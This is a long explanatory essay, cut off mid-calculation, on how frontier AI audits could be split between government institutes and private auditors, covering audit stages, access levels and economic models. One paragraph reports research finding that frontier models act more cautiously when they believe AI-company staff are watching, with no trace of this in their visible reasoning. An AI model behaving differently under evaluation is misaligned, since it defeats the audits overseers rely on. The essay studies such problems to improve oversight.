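# Dividing the Auditing of Frontier AI Between Public Bodies and Private Auditors

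## What is audited, at which stages, and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies develop them, and mostly those same companies test them and decide whether they are safe to release. A government that wants outside checks can test the models itself, rely on a market of private auditors, or combine the two.

Public and private auditing both already exist in part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that test frontier models, in some cases before release. On the private side, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledge is voluntary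 and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Researchers disagree about how to divide audits between public bodies and private auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk industries. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, and that private auditors under public supervision do much of the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to do most of the work while governments set standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists, that AI changes faster than agencies adapt, and that a state monopoly on auditing would concentrate too much power.

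The lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess models and could expect more work under such a system. These interests are a reason to read the argument closely, but they hardly refute it. The two positions are also closer than they look, since both groups want private auditors to do a good deal of the work and a public body to oversee them. They disagree about who should run the tests that involve the most dangerous secrets.

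### Audits, evaluations and the reason for outsiders

An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's claims, practices or models against a stated standard. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, giving a model a thousand chemistry questions and counting the right answers is an evaluation, but the score alone does not show whether the model is safe. An auditor would also check whether the developer ran the test properly, whether the score crosses a limit the developer promised to respect, and whether the safeguards it promised for that case exist.

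Researchers define "audit" differently. Stein and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues are stricter. They require a frontier AI audit to verify specific claims, such as how much computing went into training, and to rest on deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do in practice. By their definition, a mature practice of frontier AI auditing did not exist at the end of 2025. They do count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. METR is a non-profit that tests, among other things, how far AI models can act on their own.

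*Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that self-assessment by developers was unlikely to be enough, since a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. Brundage made a similar point at AVERI's launch, saying that AI companies should not grade their own homework (Fortune, 2026). NTIA also recognized that internal teams have the relevant material to hand, that their methods were more mature than those of outside evaluators at the time, and that the habit of measuring tends to improve how managers handle risk. Some companies and trade groups told the agency that a duty to publish internal assessments would make the assessments less thorough, because staff would stop writing down awkward information.

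A company that judges whether its own model is too risky to release loses money and market position if it decides the answer is yes, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off before a launch date. Even with good motives, a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts, and it may lack people who understand what its product could do in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. An outsider who works with several developers can also compare them and bring a safeguard that works at one company to the others.

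Brundage and colleagues point to cases in which AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release and the developers then dealt with them. This is decent evidence that outsiders can find things insiders miss, but it comes from companies that had chosen to cooperate, and the wider record is less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some of those companies may have fixed the problem quietly, but outsiders can't tell, so the tests gave the public little assurance.

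### Governance, security and the model

Stein and colleagues divide the things an auditor can examine into the developer's governance, its security and the model itself.

A governance audit examines how the company runs itself. The auditor reads documents and interviews staff to learn how the company identifies risks, what level of risk it considers too high, who is responsible for what, and what happens in an emergency. The audit can also cover the data used in training, or environmental and labour practices. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and an auditor can check whether they follow it. For example, if the framework gives one executive the final decision on a release, the auditor can check whether that executive saw the test results before deciding.

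A security audit checks how well a developer guards against theft and unauthorised use of its model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable thing to steal because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Auditors inspect buildings, rehearse the response to a breach and try to break into computer systems.

Model audits vary most. The simplest use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers; one widely used set, MMLU, covers 57 subjects ranging from mathematics to law. In adversarial tests, which are more demanding, the tester tries to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a cyberattack. In deeper adversarial tests, testers examine the model's internal workings, or give the model extra software and tools ("scaffolding") to draw out abilities that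 a plain conversation would not reveal. Auditors may also study the model's effects on users and society, for example by running experiments with human participants or monitoring real use.

Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the combination of software, hardware and the way people manage them, so auditors need to examine the company as well as the model. A model that passes every test can still do harm if thieves copy its weights, and a developer can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. When they surveyed practice at the end of 2025, they found that outside assessments concentrated on models and seldom examined safety culture or how the company was run. This is slightly odd, because auditors from other industries have the most relevant experience in governance and security.

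### Developing the test, collecting evidence, judging it

In Stein and colleagues' scheme, every audit has three stages, whatever is being audited: developing the methods and rules, applying them to collect evidence, and judging the evidence and writing the report. The scheme doesn't cover what follows the report, such as publication or a penalty.

The stages are separated because a party suited to one may be unsuited to another. A developer has the model and the computers to run it on, so it can often collect evidence faster than anyone else, but it is the least suitable party to judge the result. In cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, the operators' staff similarly help collect evidence while public bodies judge it.

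Developing the test may be the most powerful of these jobs, because whoever writes it decides which dangers count and what a bad result looks like. Even a strict judge can do little with a test that measures the wrong thing. Much of this is still unsettled for frontier AI. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria, whereas today they may end up confirming an approach that the company has already chosen.

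### Four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues compare four kinds of auditor that might do these jobs. They compare them on independence, competence, access to evidence, and resources (staff, money and computing, and how quickly these can grow).

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High: the developer neither chooses nor pays it | Slow to expand | Can build expertise if the public cares about the risk; may lack niche skills | Legal powers and security clearances |
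| Publicly appointed auditor | Potentially high: good work for the public body wins the next appointment | Tendering causes delay | Specialists from firms, universities or civil society | Depends on clearance |
| Developer-selected auditor | At risk: leniency may win repeat business | A market can grow with demand | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Internal auditor | Low: shares the developer's commercial pressures | Available at once, but varies with the company | Knows the product best; weaker on effects outside the company | Usually the best |

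The entries describe ideal types drawn from the literature on auditing, and real auditors fall short of them. Officials may hope for a job in the industry they inspect, or face political pressure. Many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting services to the companies they audit, which removes much of the advantage of public appointment.

AISI and CAISI belong in the first row, as does the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law. METR and Apollo Research, an organisation known for testing whether models deceive people, are closest to the third row because they are private bodies that work with developers by agreement. They are not typical commercial auditors, but Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators in general depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

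The table also shows that the auditor with the best access has the least independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a way round this problem in which outside evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Krywko put the idea to two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agreed that auditors need above all to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he expected auditors who were given a desk and invited to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff and go easy on them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Their objection is plausible, though it rests on experience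 rather than a trial of the scheme.

### How far into the model an auditor can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail three levels of access to the model itself.

With **black-box access**, the auditor sends the model questions and sees its outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning that precedes an answer. The developer may also supply a version that does not refuse harmful requests, so that refusals do not hide a dangerous ability. With **grey-box access**, the auditor sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or part of the numerical activity inside it. With **white-box access**, the auditor sees everything, including the weights, and can train the model further to find out what it can do.

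Deeper access mainly guards against false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. An auditor who can only question a model learns only about what they thought to ask. The answers may also depend on who the model thinks is asking. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they took the user to be, and were more cautious with users they took to be employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed any sign of this in their visible reasoning. An auditor who sees only outputs could easily miss it, and the researchers do not claim to have a solution.

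Developers, however, worry that access will expose their secrets. Even grey-box access can reveal some of them, since outsiders have used word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as any customer.

Charnock and colleagues add that access to a model is of little use without information about it and time to use both. The time outside assessors get ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not define "appropriate".

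### Two tests, stage by stage

The first example is a benchmark of multiple-choice biology questions. To develop it, somebody must decide what the audit is for, choose or write questions that measure it, and package them as software. A university could do this, or a private firm, or a public institute that publishes the benchmark for everyone to use. Collecting the evidence means running the model through the questions and recording its answers. This can take a fair amount of engineering, but a private auditor can do it because black-box access is enough and little of the information is sensitive. The developer could also run the test itself if somebody checks the conditions; otherwise it might try several times and report the best score. The judge then reads the results, decides whether further tests or corrections are needed, and writes the report. Stein and colleagues think a private market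 could handle such benchmarks under public oversight.

Developing a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker might be, which steps they would fail at without help, and what sort of answer would get them past those steps. Writing one takes biologists as well as machine-learning engineers, and the finished document is itself dangerous. Developers already keep such details out of their public reports. A public body with security clearances is an obvious choice for this work, although it may have to appoint outside scientists to do it well.

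Collecting the evidence is also slower. Experts question the model over a long period to look for particular abilities, and black-box or grey-box access may be enough for this. Other testers add scaffolding to see how much more the model can do, which requires white-box access in Stein and colleagues' outline. The developer can hardly be excluded, since its engineers understand the model and control the computers. Stein and colleagues envisage a joint team of government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer.

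Under the logic of the scheme, a public body or experts it has appointed should judge the results, rather than the developer, for two reasons. There is no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether a set of fluent, mostly correct replies would really help an untrained person, and how much help is too much. A detailed report of the findings would also be a guide to misusing the model.

Most audits fall between these two examples. Stein and colleagues place them using a "criticality" score, which rises with the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking the developer's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved.

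## A rule for dividing the work, drawn from nine existing audit regimes

Stein and colleagues derived their criticality score from industries that already have external audits. They took sectors that the US, the EU and the UK treat as critical infrastructure, kept those with a high rate of patenting, and chose one typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine audit regimes, eight American and one European. For each regime they recorded who develops the rules, who collects the evidence and who judges it, and they rated the industry on seven factors, such as how much harm a failure could do to outsiders. If public bodies do more of the auditing in industries that rate high on certain factors, a government can rate frontier AI on the same factors and see who audits industries with similar ratings.

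Existing audit regimes are a sensible place to start, because nobody has run one for frontier AI long enough to learn from it directly. The approach is weakest in its rating of AI itself, which is very uncertain.

### Seven factors and their proxies

The researchers could not measure most of the factors directly, so they looked for related published quantities to use as proxies. They then rated each value low, medium or high. The table gives the proxies, with the ratings for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and for frontier AI as it stood in 2024.

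| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a comparable event in the UK National Risk Register | High | Low to high |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant ISO standards, and the share still in development | Medium | Medium to high |
| Verification costs | Invasiveness of the test procedure | Medium | Medium to high |
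| Information sensitivity | Strictest government classification of core product information | High | Low to high |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High | Medium to high |
| Rarity of skill | Salary for a comparable job | Medium | Medium to high |
| Public attention | Google News results on the industry's risks, 2019–2024 | High | Medium |

The first four rows make up criticality. The other three affect who could supply the audits. A market with few companies needs few audits, so a public body that grows slowly can keep up, and public concern makes it easier for that body to get money and staff. If the audits require rare skills, both public bodies and private auditors may struggle to find people who have them.

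Some of the proxies are reasonable. Financial accountants' earnings of $85,000 to $95,000 a year count as low, and deep-learning engineers' earnings of $150,000 to $182,000 count as high. Verification costs are high in aviation because auditors test aircraft in real conditions of use, and low for power grids, where a simulation is enough. The researchers would have preferred to use the average price of an audit, but could not get the data.

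The news searches are a less convincing measure of public attention. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results and planes only 11.8 million, which can hardly reflect what the public worries about. The main text calls public attention to frontier AI high, but the appendix rates it medium, based on 6.5 million results.

Market concentration needs a little arithmetic. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues assumed six companies, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth:

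2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

An index above 1,000 counts as high. The number of companies comes from the EU's rules for online platforms, and the shares were not measured. The rating does not depend much on these details, since it would take ten companies of equal size to bring the index down to 1,000.

### The scores

To compare industries, the researchers gave each low rating 1 point, each medium 2 and each high 3, and took the average. Aviation has three highs (verification costs, information sensitivity and market concentration) and four mediums, so it scores (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 7 = 2.43. Accounting has three mediums and four lows, so it scores (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 7 = 1.43.

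| Regime | What auditors check | Average score | Stages in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cybersecurity of plants | 2.67 | All three |
| Aviation | Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Life sciences | Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Online platforms (EU) | Duties of very large platforms | 2.00 | All three |
| Defence contractors | Cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two |
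| Bulk power systems | Cybersecurity | 1.86 | Developing rules |
| Finance | Risk of securities | 1.50 | Developing rules |
| Telecommunications | Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | Developing rules |
| Accounting | Annual reports of public companies | 1.43 | Developing rules |

The nuclear figure averages six ratings, four highs and two mediums, but the appendix lists seven. Including the missing medium corrects the score to 18/7 = 2.57, which is still the highest of the nine.

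The table shows that public bodies take part in every stage in the four industries with the highest scores, while in the four with the lowest they mostly only write rules. Among the top four, third parties also collect evidence about online platforms and, to a lesser extent, medical software and aircraft.

### From criticality to an auditor

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first assesses criticality. If an audit concerns a severe or poorly understood risk, or needs costly checks and sensitive information, a public body or an auditor it appoints should conduct the audit. An auditor chosen by the developer is acceptable only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardized.

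The government next considers efficiency, which matters more as criticality falls. It asks who already has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could acquire them cheaply, and how many audits it will need. Radio-frequency devices, for example, come in too many kinds for a public body to test every one. The possible harm is also fairly low, and a laboratory can check a device without long trials. American regulators therefore leave the testing to private bodies and check on those bodies.

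In the last step, the government chooses who does the audit. It uses public bodies and their appointees where independence matters most, and a private market where speed and volume matter most.

The division of work can change over time. In aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, among other fields, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write standard guidelines, which allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. On this account, a public body that tests frontier models today is partly doing research for future private auditors. It can do so only if it keeps its access, because companies that discover a danger may not disclose it. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

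### The recommended split

Applied to frontier AI, the procedure produces the following division.

| Type of audit | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks | Public body, with experts it appoints | Severe harm, sensitive findings, slow manual work |
| Benchmarks and similar black-box tests | Private auditors under public supervision | Standard tasks, mostly automated, little sensitive information |
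| Governance | Private auditors under public supervision | Mature methods in other industries |
| Most security audits | Private auditors under public supervision | Mature methods in other industries |

All kinds of auditor may help develop the tests, and developers may help collect evidence in every case. One heading in the paper lists "gray- and black-box" evaluations for public bodies, but this must be a slip, since the text below it and the abstract of the published version both list grey-box and white-box evaluations.

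Some cases do not fit the table neatly. Biologists who question a model about weapons may need only black-box access, yet their findings could be as dangerous as those of a white-box test. The recommendation for public bodies covers audits that concern critical risks, need deep access and involve sensitive information, and this audit would meet every condition except deep access. The reasoning behind the rule suggests that sensitivity should decide who does the audit, because an auditor's access matters to the public mainly for what the auditor could learn and leak.

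Security is a bigger difficulty. Stein and colleagues justify private security audits by saying that the methods are fairly standardised and, with some exceptions, reveal nothing that would harm the public. A page earlier, though, they describe security audits of AI developers as unstandardised and sensitive for national security. The highest-scoring case in their study is also a cybersecurity audit, which public bodies judge themselves. A private firm could check whether a developer's staff use strong passwords and lock the server rooms. But if the audit would produce a list of ways to steal a dangerous model's weights, the study's reasoning implies that a public body should do it, or at least an auditor with a security clearance.

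### How much weight the scores can bear

The ratings for frontier AI range from five mediums and two lows, an average of 12/7 = 1.71, to six highs and one medium, an average of 20/7 = 2.86. The lowest average is below that of the power grid, where private parties do most of the auditing, and the highest is above that of nuclear cybersecurity. Half of this range comes from two ratings, possible harm and information sensitivity, which could each be anything from low to high. Using the same method, someone who thinks frontier models may help to cause a catastrophe will conclude that public bodies should test them, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will conclude the opposite.

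Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and address their recommendation to policymakers who accept their view of the risks. The method is still useful to people who reject that view, because they can use it to see that they disagree about how large the danger is and how sensitive the findings are more than about the merits of bureaucrats and firms.

The pattern is also weaker for mid-range scores than the overall averages suggest. The researchers attribute public involvement mainly to criticality and market concentration. Averaging only those five factors, using the ratings in their appendix, gives 2.6 for nuclear power and aviation and 1.4 for accounting, which fits the theory. But medical software, online platforms, defence contractors and power grids all score 2.0, and the public body's role in these four ranges from taking part in every stage to only writing rules. Frontier AI could score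 anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0, and if it scores near 2.0, the nine cases give almost no guidance on how to divide the work.

Some individual ratings look wrong. The researchers picked an accident with dangerous goods from the UK risk register for medical software, and public disorder for online platforms. Both have a "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, yet they rate the possible harm as high for medical software and low for platforms. With a low rating, medical software's score would fall from 2.29 to 2.00. The researchers also rate the harm from badly assessed securities as low, which is hard to reconcile with the 2008 financial crisis. Moderate corrections would keep the broad pattern, with nuclear power and aviation at the top, but the scores are not precise to two decimal places.

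Averaging the ratings is itself a problem because low, medium and high are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. Averaging also lets a low rating offset a high one. An audit that could expose instructions for a biological weapon is just as dangerous when many people have the skills to do the audit. Governments would do better to require a public body whenever harm or sensitivity is very high, whatever the other ratings.

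More fundamentally, the study describes who audits and does not measure whether the audits work. If an industry chose badly, following the rule would repeat the mistake. For example, accounting scores low and relies on private auditors, but private auditors signed off Enron's accounts. The study also covers only nine cases, each shaped by politics and accidents of history.

To derive a recommendation from existing regimes, Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of its industry, an idea they take from hybrid governance theory. *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2004) studies arrangements between open markets and single firms, such as franchises, cooperatives and long-running subcontracts. The partners stay legally independent but pool resources and make some decisions together. They do this when a market would coordinate them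 badly and a merger would reduce their flexibility and weaken their incentives. The theory explains the choice of arrangement by uncertainty, the costs of making and policing a deal, and how closely an investment or skill is tied to one use.

Stein and colleagues translate these into risk uncertainty, the three remaining parts of criticality, and rarity of skill, and add market concentration and public attention to account for power. An audit regime with a public supervisor and private auditors does look like a hybrid. A study that Ménard reviews offers one way such a regime might appoint its auditors. Among 38 American homebuilders, general contractors chose over 80 per cent of their subcontractors by negotiation, usually firms they had worked with for years, and put the rest of the work out to bids to keep some pressure on prices. A public body could hire from a pool of trusted testers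 in much the same way. But businesses form hybrids because the partners profit, whereas an audit is mainly supposed to protect people outside the deal. An arrangement's survival is therefore weaker evidence in its favour in auditing than in housebuilding.

Some of the facts about AI have also changed since 2024. Stein and colleagues described auditing by public bodies as limited and the future number of audits as highly uncertain. Since then, the British and American institutes have tested several models before release, and the companies' pledge to the White House has created a small but definite demand for private audits. Other inputs are old, including the salaries, the news searches and the $25 billion figure for the American generative AI market. The rating for information sensitivity had a low end because few rules then limited what developers could share. Under the study's proxy, export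 controls on frontier models are enough to make that rating high, as they are for aircraft, and this alone adds 2/7, or 0.29, to the average. Stein and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 and retitled it *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, but kept the same recommendations.

### Work that a contract cannot fully describe

Economists have asked a similar question about prisons, schools and rubbish collection. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should use its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. In the model, the choice matters only because no contract can specify everything the government wants. If one could, the government could hold either party to the same terms. A prison contract can fix the number of meals, for example, but it cannot specify exactly when a guard may use force.

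In the model, the person who runs the service can put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but lowers quality by b(e) in ways the contract does not cover. Effort *i* goes into new ideas that raise quality, worth β(i) after their costs. Each unit of effort costs 1. The total gain to society is therefore

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. The contractor keeps the whole saving, c(e), and the government suffers the loss of quality, b(e). But to be paid for a better service, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally.

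A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the loss of quality enters the negotiation. But the government can replace the employee and carry on with part of the idea. The employee bargains only over the fraction λ that would be lost without them, and gets half of that. Both parties add effort until one more unit brings them no more than it costs, which gives these conditions (a prime marks the gain or loss from one more unit):

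| | Cost cutting | Better quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2) [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too much, because b is missing from the second row, while the employee cuts them too little. Both innovate too little. The employee innovates less than the contractor unless λ is 1, which means that nobody else could use the employee's ideas.

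For example, suppose that effort e on cost cutting saves 2√e and does damage equal to e, that effort i on innovation improves quality by an amount worth 2√i, and that λ is one half. The contractor chooses e = 1, which saves 2 but does 1 of damage and takes 1 of effort, so society gains nothing from the cost cutting. The employee chooses e = 0.04, and society gains 0.32. Innovation yields a net 0.75 under the contractor and 0.44 under the employee. In total, private provision yields 0.75 and public provision 0.76, which is almost the same. If better quality is worth twice as much, or 4√i, private provision is clearly better, by 3 to 2.07.

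Hart and colleagues show that private provision is better when cost cutting does little damage, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives to innovate. Public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, as long as innovation matters little or public employees have about as much reason to innovate as contractors. Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be better or worse.

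They applied this to American prisons and concluded that there was a plausible case against private ones. The professional standards mostly required prisons to have written policies, with few requirements for what the policies should contain. A comparison in Tennessee found 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in two public ones. Different reporting habits may explain some of that gap, and three prisons are a small sample. But a similar problem arises in AI auditing, where a contract can easily require a report on dangerous abilities but cannot easily require that someone look hard for them.

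### A benchmark run and an expert adversarial test

A benchmark run is similar to rubbish collection, which Hart and colleagues think private firms should do. The contract can specify the questions, AI model version, settings and number of attempts, and require the auditor to hand over the logs. A public body could repeat a sample of the questions to check the scores. An auditor who finds a cheaper way to run the software does no harm, so b is small. Under both the economic model and the study of nine industries, private auditors should do this work.

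Expert adversarial testing is harder to assign. The contract can fix the number of experts, their qualifications and their hours, but it cannot specify persistence or imagination. A tester who gives up after twenty obvious questions and one who spends a month on the problem may both report that they found no danger. The auditor saves money by giving up early, and the public bears the risk, so b is large, which favours public provision.

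The value of innovation, by contrast, favours private auditors. Test methods for frontier AI are immature and models change quickly, so a better way to draw out a hidden ability could be worth far more than a cheaper test. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons manufacturers partly for this reason, but a government can check a missile by requiring it to hit its target in a trial. An audit is harder to check because nobody knows in advance which dangers a thorough test of a new model ought to find. A public body could partly address this problem by giving auditors a model with a planted dangerous ability and seeing whether they discover it. Without such a check, adversarial testing combines high damage from cost cutting with high value from innovation, and Hart and colleagues' model gives no clear answer for that combination.

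Public provision does better when λ is high, as it is for employees whom the government would struggle to replace. Expert testers are scarce, so in theory a public institute with a few exceptional ones should innovate nearly as much as a private firm. This assumes that the testers can bargain for a share of what their ideas are worth, which civil service pay scales may not allow. The model also leaves out the possibility that some testers care more about the work than the money.

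Shleifer, in *State versus Private Ownership*, is more sceptical of public provision. He would keep it for cases where four conditions all hold: cost cutting can do serious damage that no contract prevents, innovation matters little, competition is weak, and suppliers have little reputation to lose. His example is operating Air Force One. In adversarial testing, cost cutting can clearly do such damage, but innovation also matters. Competition is unlikely to help much, because it protects quality only when buyers want a good product and can recognise one. A developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient auditor. Reputation works slowly, since years may pass before anyone learns that a test missed something.

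But Shleifer also describes two exceptions that fit AI testing fairly well. The first is non-profit organisations, which have less reason to cut corners because nobody can keep the savings as profit, and which may care about quality for its own sake. This argument favours organisations such as METR over commercial firms. The second is work where the government often changes its mind about what it needs. A contractor has to renegotiate each change and can charge heavily for it, which is one reason governments run their own foreign services. A public body that finds a worrying ability halfway through a test can move its staff to the new problem the same day.

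The economic argument supports the private half of the recommended split more firmly than the public half. For the most dangerous tests, it gives some support to a mixed team in which public officials decide what to look for and when to stop, while outside specialists bring new methods. Stein and colleagues propose a similar team and want the public body in charge largely for the sake of secrecy. The economic model can treat secrecy as one more kind of quality, and Shleifer notes that a weapons contractor may invest less in it than the government would like. He still prefers the contractor because he expects it to produce better weapons. Whether that reasoning holds for biological or cyber threats depends on how much damage one leak could do, which the model cannot estimate.

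### Who should write the tests

Stein and colleagues say little about who should develop which test, except that every kind of auditor may help. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, addresses that question. The memo shares three authors with the study of nine industries and reuses parts of that study's framework, so it refines the earlier argument but does not independently confirm it.

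The memo lists four options for a government. Its AI safety institute can write the evaluation alone, write it with contracted experts, give outsiders grants to write one independently, or leave the job to the developer. An institute that works alone spends a lot and does nothing to build up other test writers. Contracted experts add specialist knowledge but require more coordination. Grants encourage experiments and let several groups work on the same problem, but give the government less control over quality. Developers have an obvious interest in making the test easy.

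To choose between them, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can do the work, which depends on skills, money, security clearances and access to models. For example, evaluators need deeper access to a model whose weights will be public, because malicious users will be able to retrain it too. The government then looks for the capable candidate that would work fastest and has suitable incentives. If the incentives are poor, it asks whether a public body could tell that the evaluation had failed, and how long that would take.

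The memo works through three examples:

- To test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with nearly white-box access, the institute should write the evaluation in-house. The work may need classified information as well as deep access.
- To test whether a model helps people towards such weapons using unclassified knowledge, the government should fund several outside groups. They could run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The government might also require developers to write evaluations that others can verify.
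- To test misuse in cyberattacks with black-box access, the memo recommends the same mixture of grants and possible duties on developers, since much of the expertise is outside government and most of the information is not secret.

The first two examples both concern biological weapons but get different answers. This improves on a rule that assigns whole areas of risk to public bodies. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological evaluations, such as testing how well a model solves ordinary laboratory problems, needs no clearance. A public institute with a small staff could leave that work to universities and spend its time on the work only it can do. The memo also treats urgency as a factor, so if a serious danger could be close and no good test exists, whoever can write one fastest should begin.

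The third example shows how much is still left to judgement. The memo rates the possible harm from cyber misuse as high, the risk as uncertain and the methods as poorly standardised. All three ratings call for a public body under the criticality rule, but the memo assigns the work to outsiders because they have the skills and the information is mostly open. The two recommendations do not strictly conflict, because writing a test is different from running it. They would conflict if the test-writers had to try their methods on the model under audit.

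Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that this often happens. Some techniques for drawing out a model's abilities work only after repeated trials on that model, so whoever writes the test needs nearly as much access as whoever runs it. People who interpret the results may also need to know in detail how the test was built. Having a university develop the test, a firm collect the results and a public body judge them can therefore lose information at every handover.

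Auditing a company separately from its models carries a similar risk. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a public institute finds that a model can help with cyberattacks, but judges this acceptable because the developer restricts who may use the unprotected version. A private auditor reviews the access rules without knowing what the institute found, and judges them adequate for an ordinary commercial product. Both have done their jobs properly, but neither has noticed that the rules are too weak for this model. To prevent this, somebody has to read both reports in full, and the obvious candidate is the public body that supervises the private auditors.

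## Testing by government institutes

AISI and CAISI already run the kind of test that Stein and colleagues would assign to public bodies. AISI has been more open than CAISI in 2026, so outsiders know more about how AISI works and where it has gone wrong.

### From the agreement to the report

A government institute first chooses which model to test. AISI said in October 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day. Unless the weights are public, an institute then needs the developer's agreement. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI will test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release to find out whether their abilities pose cybersecurity risks. AISI and CAISI agreed in 2024 to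 test models jointly, and at the end of that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The developer then provides access to the model, often in an unfinished version. For cyber tests, AISI switches off the developer's classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) because a determined attacker may find a way round them.

AISI's main cyber tests use "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. The testers give the model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work through many steps alone. AISI runs its tests on Inspect, its own open-source software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. Sharing the software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's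 test.

A model may take a different route each time, so the testers repeat the task. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete a range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it does. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate.

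Failures are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

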